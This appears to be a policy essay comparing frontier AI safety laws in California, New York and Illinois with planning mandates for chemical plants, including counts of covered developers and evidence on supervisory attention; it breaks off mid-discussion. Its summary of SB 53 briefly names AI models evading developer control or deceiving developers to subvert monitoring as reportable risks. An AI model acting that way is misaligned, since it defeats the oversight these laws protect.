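# Frontier AI laws that cover a few developers, compared with planning mandates that cover thousands of plants

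## What planning mandates and frontier AI laws require

Management-based regulation requires each firm to analyse its own risks, then write and follow a plan for controlling them, without prescribing the method or the result. American regulators adopted it for chemical plants and food processors in the 1990s. Since September 2025, three states have applied it to the companies that train the most powerful AI models: California with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

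The chemical laws cover thousands of plants, while the AI laws cover perhaps five to fifteen developers. Some differences that seem to result from these numbers come from the wording of the statutes, so this section first describes what each law requires firms to do.

### Rules about planning, method and results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules into three types by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation prescribes a method, such as fitting floating roofs to a chemical plant's solvent tanks. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a yearly cap on the solvent vapour the plant releases, and lets the plant choose how to meet it. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, while the firm is still planning. It requires the plant to work out where solvent could escape, decide what to do about it, write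 the decision down and check that staff carry it out.

Coglianese and Lazer argued that planning rules work best where firms differ considerably from one another and the regulator cannot easily measure the outcome. Chemical plants meet both conditions. A refinery and a chlorine repackager have little equipment in common, and because an explosion may happen only once in several decades, an inspector has no outcome to measure in an ordinary year. The case for planning rules for AI developers rests almost entirely on the difficulty of measurement. A handful of companies building rather similar systems could in principle all follow one prescribed method, if anyone knew a good one, but nobody can measure how much a model would contribute to a future catastrophe.

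The drawback is vagueness about what counts as good management. A firm can write a plan with every required heading and still manage its risks badly, and a regulator who has only the plan may not be able to tell.

### What a chemical plant must do

A planning mandate is a management-based law for industrial plants. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 is among the loosest. A plant that uses more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must track how much of it enters the process, how much leaves in the product and how much becomes waste. It must then look for ways to use less and assess whether each is technically and economically feasible. A state-licensed planner certifies the plan, and the plant updates it every two years. The state receives a summary, while the full document stays on site. The plant does not have to carry out any of the options it finds. New Jersey's Pollution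 Prevention Act of 1991 works in much the same way, on a five-year cycle. Both laws only just fit the definition above, because they require firms to plan but rely on the firms' interest in saving money on chemicals to get the plans carried out.

Accident law is stricter. After the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, began work on a process safety management standard. In 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to finish it, and the rule followed in 1992. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, the rule covers any employer, from oil companies to wastewater works, that holds more than a specified amount of a listed toxic, flammable, reactive or explosive chemical. The employer must start with a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of what could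 go wrong at each step, and redo it at least every five years. It must then write operating procedures, provide training, inspect equipment, review any significant change to the process before making it, investigate accidents and near misses, and audit its own compliance every three years. OSHA does not approve the analysis in advance, but sees the paperwork when an inspector visits.

The Risk Management Program of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers many of the same plants, but its purpose is to protect people outside the fence. A plant with more than a threshold quantity of a listed substance must model a worst-case release, record its accidents of the past five years, run a prevention programme and arrange for emergency response. For the more hazardous processes, the prevention programme is largely the one OSHA requires. The plant sends the resulting risk management plan to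 EPA and updates it at least every five years. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024) enlarged the prevention duties. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed on 24 February 2026, would cut back several of the additions, including provisions on analysing safer technologies, but would keep the underlying duty to plan. In August, lawyers at Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that they expected a final rule before the end of the year.

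Penalties under these federal rules are modest per violation, but those under the Clean Air Act, which authorises EPA's programme, accumulate daily. Under the 2025 penalty scale, OSHA could fine an employer up to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. EPA could seek up to $124,426 per violation for each day it lasted.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires major AI developers to publish safety frameworks. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature noted that the major developers already did this voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, reproduces the findings in full in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

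The statute defines two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The planning duty applies only to large frontier developers.

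Covered developers must plan for catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

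A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework. Several concern the decision to release a model: how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests whether a model has reached them, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The others are outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, the use of national and international standards, updates to the framework, and the risk from the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with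 a justification within 30 days.

The company must describe its approach to each topic, but the statute sets no minimum for how good the approach must be. The statute also requires the company to "comply with" its own framework, and California can fine it for failing to do so. This goes further than Massachusetts goes with its plants, but the company's drafting decides how much the state can hold it to. A promise to run a named test before every release is easy to break and easy to enforce, unlike a promise to evaluate models appropriately.

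A frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer need only give the release date, the languages, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to get in touch. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may put all this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model.

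**Internal use.** SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. But a large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from internal use. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from the public-records law.

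**Incident reports.** A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, though by then the report gives little warning. A model that deceives its own developer counts even if nobody is injured, provided it does so to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test built to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymous and aggregate form.

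**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not prevent or punish a covered employee's report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

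**Penalties.** Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. A developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, fails to follow its framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish a short transparency report, but the act attaches no civil penalty if they do not.

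### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text has neither the fines of up to $30 million nor the compulsory audits mentioned in older descriptions.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, and ten framework topics. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. That is almost correct, but New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. An attorney general might use that difference to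 challenge a vague framework.

The larger differences concern the regulator. New York creates a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe one has. The office also receives summaries of internal-use risk, quarterly unless it agrees to a different schedule.

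New York also has something close to a register. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its principal owners and three contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years. Developers share the cost of running the office. The office publishes the list of companies that have filed, and can charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. It may also write rules, including ones that add reporting duties, so New York's requirements could grow without a new statute.

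The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and $3 million for each later one, again only from large frontier developers. The act has no whistleblower section.

### The Illinois law

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. It was the first of the three laws to require a yearly outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles the earlier laws. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same ten topics, and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It also requires a disclosure statement with a fee, renewable every year rather than every two. Its whistleblower protection is similar to California's but lacks California's rules on burden of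 proof and legal fees. Reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and incident reports also go to the attorney general.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the Illinois act as a whole, including the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules, and 1 January 2028 for the framework and the audit. The text sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports, so on a plain reading those start in 2027. For a year, a large frontier developer would then have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require it to have, although in practice California already requires one.

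Each year the company hires a third-party auditor with experience in frontier-model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

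The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The audit clause does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good, so a company with undemanding commitments could pass every year. Still, neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check that it has kept its commitments.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
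|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| Planning duty | Publish and follow a framework | Same, described "in detail" | Same, with a yearly independent audit |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
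| Enforcer of main duties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum civil penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine concluded that the three laws together create a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models deploy them in all three states. This seems right for a company that sells nationwide, which must then meet the strictest version of each duty. From 2028, such a company will have to publish a framework, undergo a yearly audit and report incidents within three days, wherever its head office is.

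The AI laws differ from the planning mandates in ways that have nothing to do with how many firms each law covers. They require more public disclosure but are less specific. A developer must publish its framework on its website, while a plant's hazard analysis mostly stays in the plant. But OSHA's rule lists procedures that every covered employer must have, including equipment inspections, and the AI laws have nothing so concrete. The AI penalties are not clearly heavier. At EPA's 2025 rate, a violation that lasts nine days exposes a plant to more than $1 million, the most that a developer can owe for a first violation of its main duties. No one yet knows whether a court would count violations of a framework by the day, by the model or by the broken promise.

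### What the number of firms might change

The number of regulated firms could matter in four ways. The most obvious is scrutiny per firm, meaning how much staff time the regulator spends on each firm, how often it reviews the firm and how deep its access is. An office that regulates ten companies could read every framework line by line if it had enough staff and the authority to ask follow-up questions. No agency can do that for thousands of plants.

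Peer learning, in which a firm improves its safety practice because of what happened at another firm or what that firm disclosed, might be stronger or weaker among a few AI developers than among thousands of plants. Ten developers can follow one another's publications closely, but they are rivals and have fewer accidents to learn from. Their small number could also make their safety documents or practices converge faster, either toward those of the most careful developer or toward those of the least careful.

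The remaining worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates over the public's. A regulator may come to depend on a few wealthy companies when they fund it and employ most of the people who understand the technology. It is less clear that extending the law to a thousand smaller companies would reduce the wealthy companies' influence.

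## How many are regulated, and what should be counted

When EPA amended its Risk Management Program in 2024, it counted about 11,740 plants under the rule. State planning laws cover fewer plants. Massachusetts's toxics law, for example, covers several hundred. No state has yet published a list of the AI developers that must write a frontier AI framework, but public evidence suggests that about five companies exceed both of SB 53's thresholds and that perhaps another five may.

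### Plants, firms and models

Those figures give a ratio of more than 2,000 to one, which exaggerates the difference because EPA counts plants and California counts companies. Tyson Foods, the meat producer, settled with EPA in 2013 over the ammonia refrigeration systems at 23 of its plants in Kansas, Iowa, Missouri and Nebraska, and it owned more plants in other states. If every owner had 23 plants, the 11,740 plants would belong to about 510 companies, or about 100 for each of the five developers. The number of owners must be well above 510, since the programme also covers water utilities and farm suppliers with only a site or two. Counting companies on both sides therefore makes the gap much smaller than the raw figures suggest, but still very large.

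The AI laws mix units too. They require a framework from each company but a transparency report for each model. Anthropic released five versions of Claude between 5 February and 9 June 2026, according to a table of models from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. If all five used enough computing to count as frontier models, California required five transparency reports from Anthropic in that period.

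The right unit to count depends on the comparison. A regulator's workload grows with the number of plants to inspect or models to review. Lobbying and commercial rivalry happen between companies, so for those it makes sense to compare AI developers with the parent companies of chemical plants rather than the plants themselves.

### Which developers pass both thresholds

SB 53 has two thresholds, 10^26 training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue. The first is harder to check because developers rarely publish how many operations they used in training. Epoch AI estimates this number from hardware and training time where it can, and otherwise from a model's scores on standard tests. The table also gives each company's total computing capacity, taken from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

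| Developer | Largest public estimate of training compute | Capacity, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^26 (GPT-4.5) | 1.74 million | Over $40 billion a year, at the rate of August 2026 |
| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | 1.19 million | Reportedly $65 billion a year, at the rate of July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from 2023) | 1.58 million | Parent company far above the line |
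| Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | 1.00 million | Far above the line |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 (Grok 4, speculative) | 0.62 million | Under $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it |

The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold, but the newer figure is almost four times the threshold. When Epoch checked its method of estimating compute from test scores against models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

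The largest public estimates of training compute for Google's and Meta's models are only about half the threshold, so the companies' computing capacity is better evidence of whether they have crossed it. About 100,000 H100s running for a month at 40% of their peak speed would perform 10^26 operations. SpaceXAI, which has the least capacity of the five, could do that with a sixth of its chips. Google has more than twice SpaceXAI's capacity, so it would be surprising if it had never trained a model that large. Meta is the least certain of the five to have done so, though its newest models have no public estimate.

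Revenue is easier to determine. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. SB 53 instead uses actual revenue from the previous calendar year, but the difference hardly matters for the two big independent companies. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, so its revenue for that year must have passed $500 million.

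xAI's own sales might have left SpaceXAI near the revenue threshold, but California's law also counts the revenue of affiliates, which include any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. SpaceX's income from rocket launches and satellite internet therefore counts.

The companies' behaviour fits this list. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A company might publish a framework voluntarily, so publication does not prove that the law covers that company.

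Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are the next candidates. All three have the revenue and access to enough chips, but no public estimate puts one of their own models above 10^26. Adding them brings the count to eight. The Chinese technology companies Alibaba and ByteDance would bring it to ten if they crossed that threshold. The count should become less uncertain in 2027, when New York's new office begins to publish the names of developers that have filed disclosure statements.

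### Why published counts differ

In mid-2025, while SB 53 was still a bill with a $100 million revenue threshold, its supporters could name only two developers, OpenAI and xAI, that were publicly known to have met both tests. Around the same time, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten, describing the industry without checking each firm against a statute. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies. They include Cohere, the coding start-up Magic and the South Korean company Naver, none of which is known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. By then, twenty companies had promised to publish such a policy under an agreement first made at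 a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law covers five to eight companies, which agrees with the evidence above. But it also wrongly states that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), xAI's Grok 3 passed the threshold in February 2025, seven months before SB 53 became law. Even GPT-4, released in 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold by Epoch's estimate. The error matters because, if no finished model had passed the threshold, the law could cover five to eight companies only if each of them had such a training run in progress.

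### Hard cases

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of SB 53's threshold. By that estimate, DeepSeek is not a frontier developer. Alibaba easily passes the revenue test, but the largest estimate for one of its models is 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is also below the threshold. If Alibaba did cross the threshold, being based in China would not exempt it. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, and the state will probably apply it to companies that sell there. But a penalty could be hard to collect from a company with few American assets. A Californian firm that only hosts a downloaded Chinese model is not a developer under SB 53, because it has not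 trained the model.

This leaves out some models that matter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

**A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model.** On the natural reading of SB 53, a start-up that lightly adapts a large model is not covered, because a frontier developer must itself use more than 10^26 operations. The definition, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". SB 53 includes later fine-tuning when it counts the operations behind a model, but on this reading the start-up does not inherit the original developer's total.

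Under that reading, a model could exceed the threshold without making any company a frontier developer. For example, one company could train a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company could train it further with another 6 × 10^25, so that only their combined total exceeds the threshold. No such case is publicly known, but it becomes more plausible as developers use more computation in the later stages of training. One version of SB 1047, the stricter California bill that preceded SB 53, would have had a new state agency set a separate computing threshold for fine-tuned models, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

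A training run of 10^26 operations cost perhaps $70 million in mid-2024, which a well-funded start-up could afford before it had any customers. The start-up Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on sale. A company like that could train a model far above the 10^26 threshold and still not need a framework, because its revenue would be too low.

The calendar adds a further delay, because a developer whose sales surge in February stays outside the planning duty until the following January. If that developer grew as fast as Anthropic did in 2025, its revenue run rate could multiply ninefold by then.

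### What moves the count

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is fixed, while the cost of reaching it is falling. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its estimates ranged from 10 to 80 for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030, depending mostly on investment and on how many developers stay near the frontier.

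These are counts of models. The number of regulated companies will grow more slowly, because the same few developers keep releasing new models and because each company must also exceed the revenue threshold. You and Bye found that every dedicated model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had a revenue run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026. The computing threshold was the main limit on the number of regulated companies in mid-2025, but if Epoch is roughly right, the revenue threshold will be the main limit by 2030.

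Changes in training methods can have the opposite effect. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, around a sixth as many as GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI had too few chips to commit half of them for months to one enormous run of pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI could get similar gains with far less computing power by training an existing model to reason.

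OpenAI remains a frontier developer under SB 53 because it once trained GPT-4.5. But if the estimate is right, GPT-5 is not a frontier model, so the law would not require a transparency report for it. A newcomer that copied GPT-5's lower-compute approach might reach the frontier without ever being covered. This gap may not last, because the compute used for reasoning training was rising so fast that it was becoming comparable to pretraining compute, and SB 53 counts both.

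Revenue growth brings more developers under these laws. OpenAI's sales tripled in the year to August 2026. At that rate, a developer earning $100 million a year would reach the $500 million threshold in about 18 months. Accounting choices could also put two developers with identical sales on opposite sides of the threshold. You and Bye note that when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price while OpenAI books only its own share.

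Legislators can also change the thresholds, and late in the 2025 session they raised the one for revenue from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The change probably exempted nobody at the time, because the developers most likely to fall between the two figures, such as Mistral in France and some of the Chinese laboratories, had no model publicly estimated above 10^26 training operations. It will matter more as computing gets cheaper and mid-sized companies cross that computing threshold.

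The same amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Instead, the California Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations each year on whether and how to update the definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same yearly duty. The department cannot adopt a new threshold itself, so any change will require a bill.

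### Should the law cover companies or models?

California's first attempt, SB 1047, relied on properties of the model. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that the bill's supporters wanted a rough marker for the generation after GPT-4 and never claimed that models become dangerous at 10^26. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

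OpenAI's release of its o1 models, around the same time, showed how quickly such a marker can become unreliable. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and the model performed better when it used more computing to do so, which a training threshold does not measure. The smaller o3-mini soon matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly took far fewer than 10^26 operations.

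Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can define training compute cleanly. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether the compute used to generate that data counts. It is also unclear whether to count a failed run twice when the developer restarts it. If models eventually keep learning after release, almost all their compute might qualify as training. Regulators could in theory stop using compute as a proxy and cover any model with dangerous abilities, but that would reward developers for not looking for those abilities.

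They propose regulating the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The size of a company's research budget changes more slowly than the way it builds models, and legislators can understand it without technical training. They also point out that some dangers don't come from a single model. A developer might fail to screen employees who could sabotage its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a training method. Two models that are harmless separately could also be dangerous in combination. American banking law similarly sets many rules by the size of the institution, whereas drug law starts from the individual product.

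SB 53 is a hybrid of the two approaches. A single large model is enough to bring a company under the law, and the company's framework must then cover company-wide matters such as internal governance. But the framework applies only to the developer's frontier models, so a dangerous combination of smaller models could escape it. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipated such a hybrid and thought it could be a sensible intermediate step.

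A spending test would cover well-funded laboratories with no revenue, which SB 53's planning duty misses, but it could miss others. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, so a $1 billion threshold might well have excluded it that year, when it was already one of the leading developers.

The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto was more sceptical of measuring companies. Its June 2025 report advised against generic developer-level thresholds, because a small company can build a very capable model and a huge one may build only minor models. The group considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but thought it worked best in combination with others. SB 53 does combine compute with a second measure, but that measure is revenue, the kind of general company statistic the group distrusted. The group's disagreement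 with Ball and Ramakrishnan is narrower than it looks, because their trigger measures spending on advanced AI, which a supermarket chain with enormous sales would never meet.

The obvious way to avoid a company-level rule is to split the research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot with so few firms at the frontier. Easier detection is an advantage of regulating only a few firms. California's affiliate rule already counts the revenue of affiliated companies together.

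One worry is that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. If many small companies could build a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, a law aimed at the largest spenders would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this beyond heavy investment in making infrastructure more resilient. They maintain only that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

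## Scrutiny per firm, and what more of it achieves

Scrutiny per firm combines staff time, frequency of review and depth of access. The first two are easy to express as the number of staff per plant or firm and the chance that the regulator reviews a given one in a year. Depth is harder to score. It can range from a filed summary alone to internal records, employees and working equipment.

The chance of review can be high while the depth is low, or the reverse. If an office read every frontier AI framework on the day of publication, the chance of review would be 100%, but the reviews would have hardly any depth. An EPA inspector who walks through a refinery examines it in considerable depth, but decades may pass before the next inspection.

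### Chemical plants: 35 inspectors for more than 11,000 sites

EPA had 35 credentialed inspectors for the Risk Management Program in 2020, the fewest in a decade, according to *Chemical Accident Prevention* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). EPA's yearly inspections had fallen from 625 in 2012 to 284 in 2019. At that rate, EPA would inspect 2.4% of the 11,740 plants it counted in 2024 each year, and would take 41 years to visit them all once. Each of the 35 inspectors would be responsible for 335 plants. Using GAO's count of 11,444 plants in December 2020 gives almost the same results.

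The 41-year average slightly overstates the time between EPA's visits, because nine states and four counties inspect some or all of their own plants. State and local programmes covered 16% of plants in 2007. If that share still holds, EPA is responsible for roughly 9,900 plants and visits each one every 35 years on average. EPA also gives priority to plants it considers high-risk because they have many neighbours, a record of serious accidents or very large stocks of chemicals. There were about 1,800 of these at the time of GAO's report, and even if EPA had spent all 284 of its yearly inspections on them, it would have needed more than six years to visit them all.

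Newer figures are harder to compare. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* gives 472 "compliance monitoring activities" for fiscal year 2025, but that total includes work under other chemical-safety laws. Even if all of them had been Risk Management Program inspections, the yearly rate would have been only 4%. The 2024 edition lists 133 programme inspections in the first three quarters of that fiscal year, a pace of about 177 a year, well below 2019.

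The shortage dates back to at least 2009, when the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Implementation of the Risk Management Program* found that EPA had never inspected or audited 296 of the 493 high-risk plants it oversaw directly, more than eight years after the first plans were due. At 151 of those 296, a worst-case accident could affect 100,000 people or more.

The inspector general's figures also show a loose relationship between staffing and inspections across EPA's regional offices. Region 3 had one enforcement post for every 199 plants and had inspected 22 of its 23 high-risk plants. Region 6, which includes Texas, had one for every 922 plants and had inspected 28 of 185. But Region 8 had almost as few staff per plant as Region 6 and had still inspected 13 of its 20 high-risk plants.

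State and local programmes had one post for every 71 plants, while EPA had one for every 473, or one for every 266 counting 19 inspectors it employed under a separate scheme. The state and local programmes had inspected more than 70% of their plants, compared with EPA's 26%. New Jersey and Delaware funded their programmes by charging the plants a fee. Nevada, under its own state law, reviewed every plant at least once every five years. So EPA's 41-year interval reflects its budget as well as the number of plants. With enough funding, regulators can visit each of thousands of sites every few years, though they can't watch them almost permanently.

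An EPA inspection combines a site visit with a review of documents. Inspectors check whether the plant used a suitable method to find its main hazards, whether it has trained its staff, and whether the safeguards in its plan physically exist. Officials in one EPA region told GAO that their inspectors check whether a plant has guarded against the hazards it identified, but not whether it identified them all. Inspectors in another region look up flood maps before they visit, so they can notice when a plant has ignored a flood risk. Under a planning law, the firm lists the hazards itself, so a reviewer who works only from that list will miss whatever the firm missed.

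EPA does not know how much its inspections achieve. EPA's *OSWER Risk Management Program Evaluation Scoping Project* (2013) concluded that the agency's data could not be used to test whether inspections change how plants behave or how often they have accidents. The evidence from banking is better, partly because bank supervisors record their hours.

### Banks and reactors with their own supervisors

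In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks). The total of 120 to 160 people was around four times as many as EPA had for all its plants in 2020. But these companies are very different from plants. The largest had $2.6 trillion in assets, while a plant under EPA's programme may be a single refrigerated warehouse.

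The bank teams monitor continuously. Large banks send them daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the teams regularly meet people at all levels of the bank, including its board. They also occasionally examine one subject in depth. Supervisors who follow a single bank for years get to know its systems and managers, so they can more easily notice changes.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and gives its resident inspectors offices at the power plants they watch, which is possible partly because the country has only 54 such plants. Being on site makes sense when the danger comes from equipment such as pumps and valves. Bank supervisors can do most of their work from documents and calls. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another American bank regulator, still tends to keep staff at large banks, while British regulators tend not to. AI developers could probably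 also be supervised mostly from documents and calls, except when a supervisor needs to test a model whose weights are too sensitive to leave the building.

### What extra attention did to banks

Supervisors spend more time on banks that are already in trouble, so a simple comparison of closely watched banks with the rest would make supervision look like a cause of bad loans. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the geography of the Federal Reserve to avoid this problem.

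The Federal Reserve divides the United States into twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913. Each district's Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies headquartered there. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while those ranked sixth to tenth in the New York district averaged $291 billion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be among the largest in its district while a very similar bank elsewhere ranks much lower. If supervisors concentrate on the largest few banks in their district, the two banks will get different amounts of attention for a reason unrelated to their riskiness.

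Bank supervisors do spend more time on the largest banks in their districts. Using staff time records from 2006 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues found that top-ranked banks received two to three times as many supervisory hours as similar banks, even after adjusting for size, complexity, recent performance and supervisors' confidential risk ratings. They counted a bank as top-ranked if it was among the five largest in its district or within 25% of the fifth-largest in size.

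The first version of the study found a much smaller gap. *How Does Supervision Affect Banks?* (2016), a summary by the same three economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, put the gap at 15 to 50%. The larger figure, from a 2019 revision, strengthens the claim that rank attracts attention, but it also means that a given fall in risk took more extra hours.

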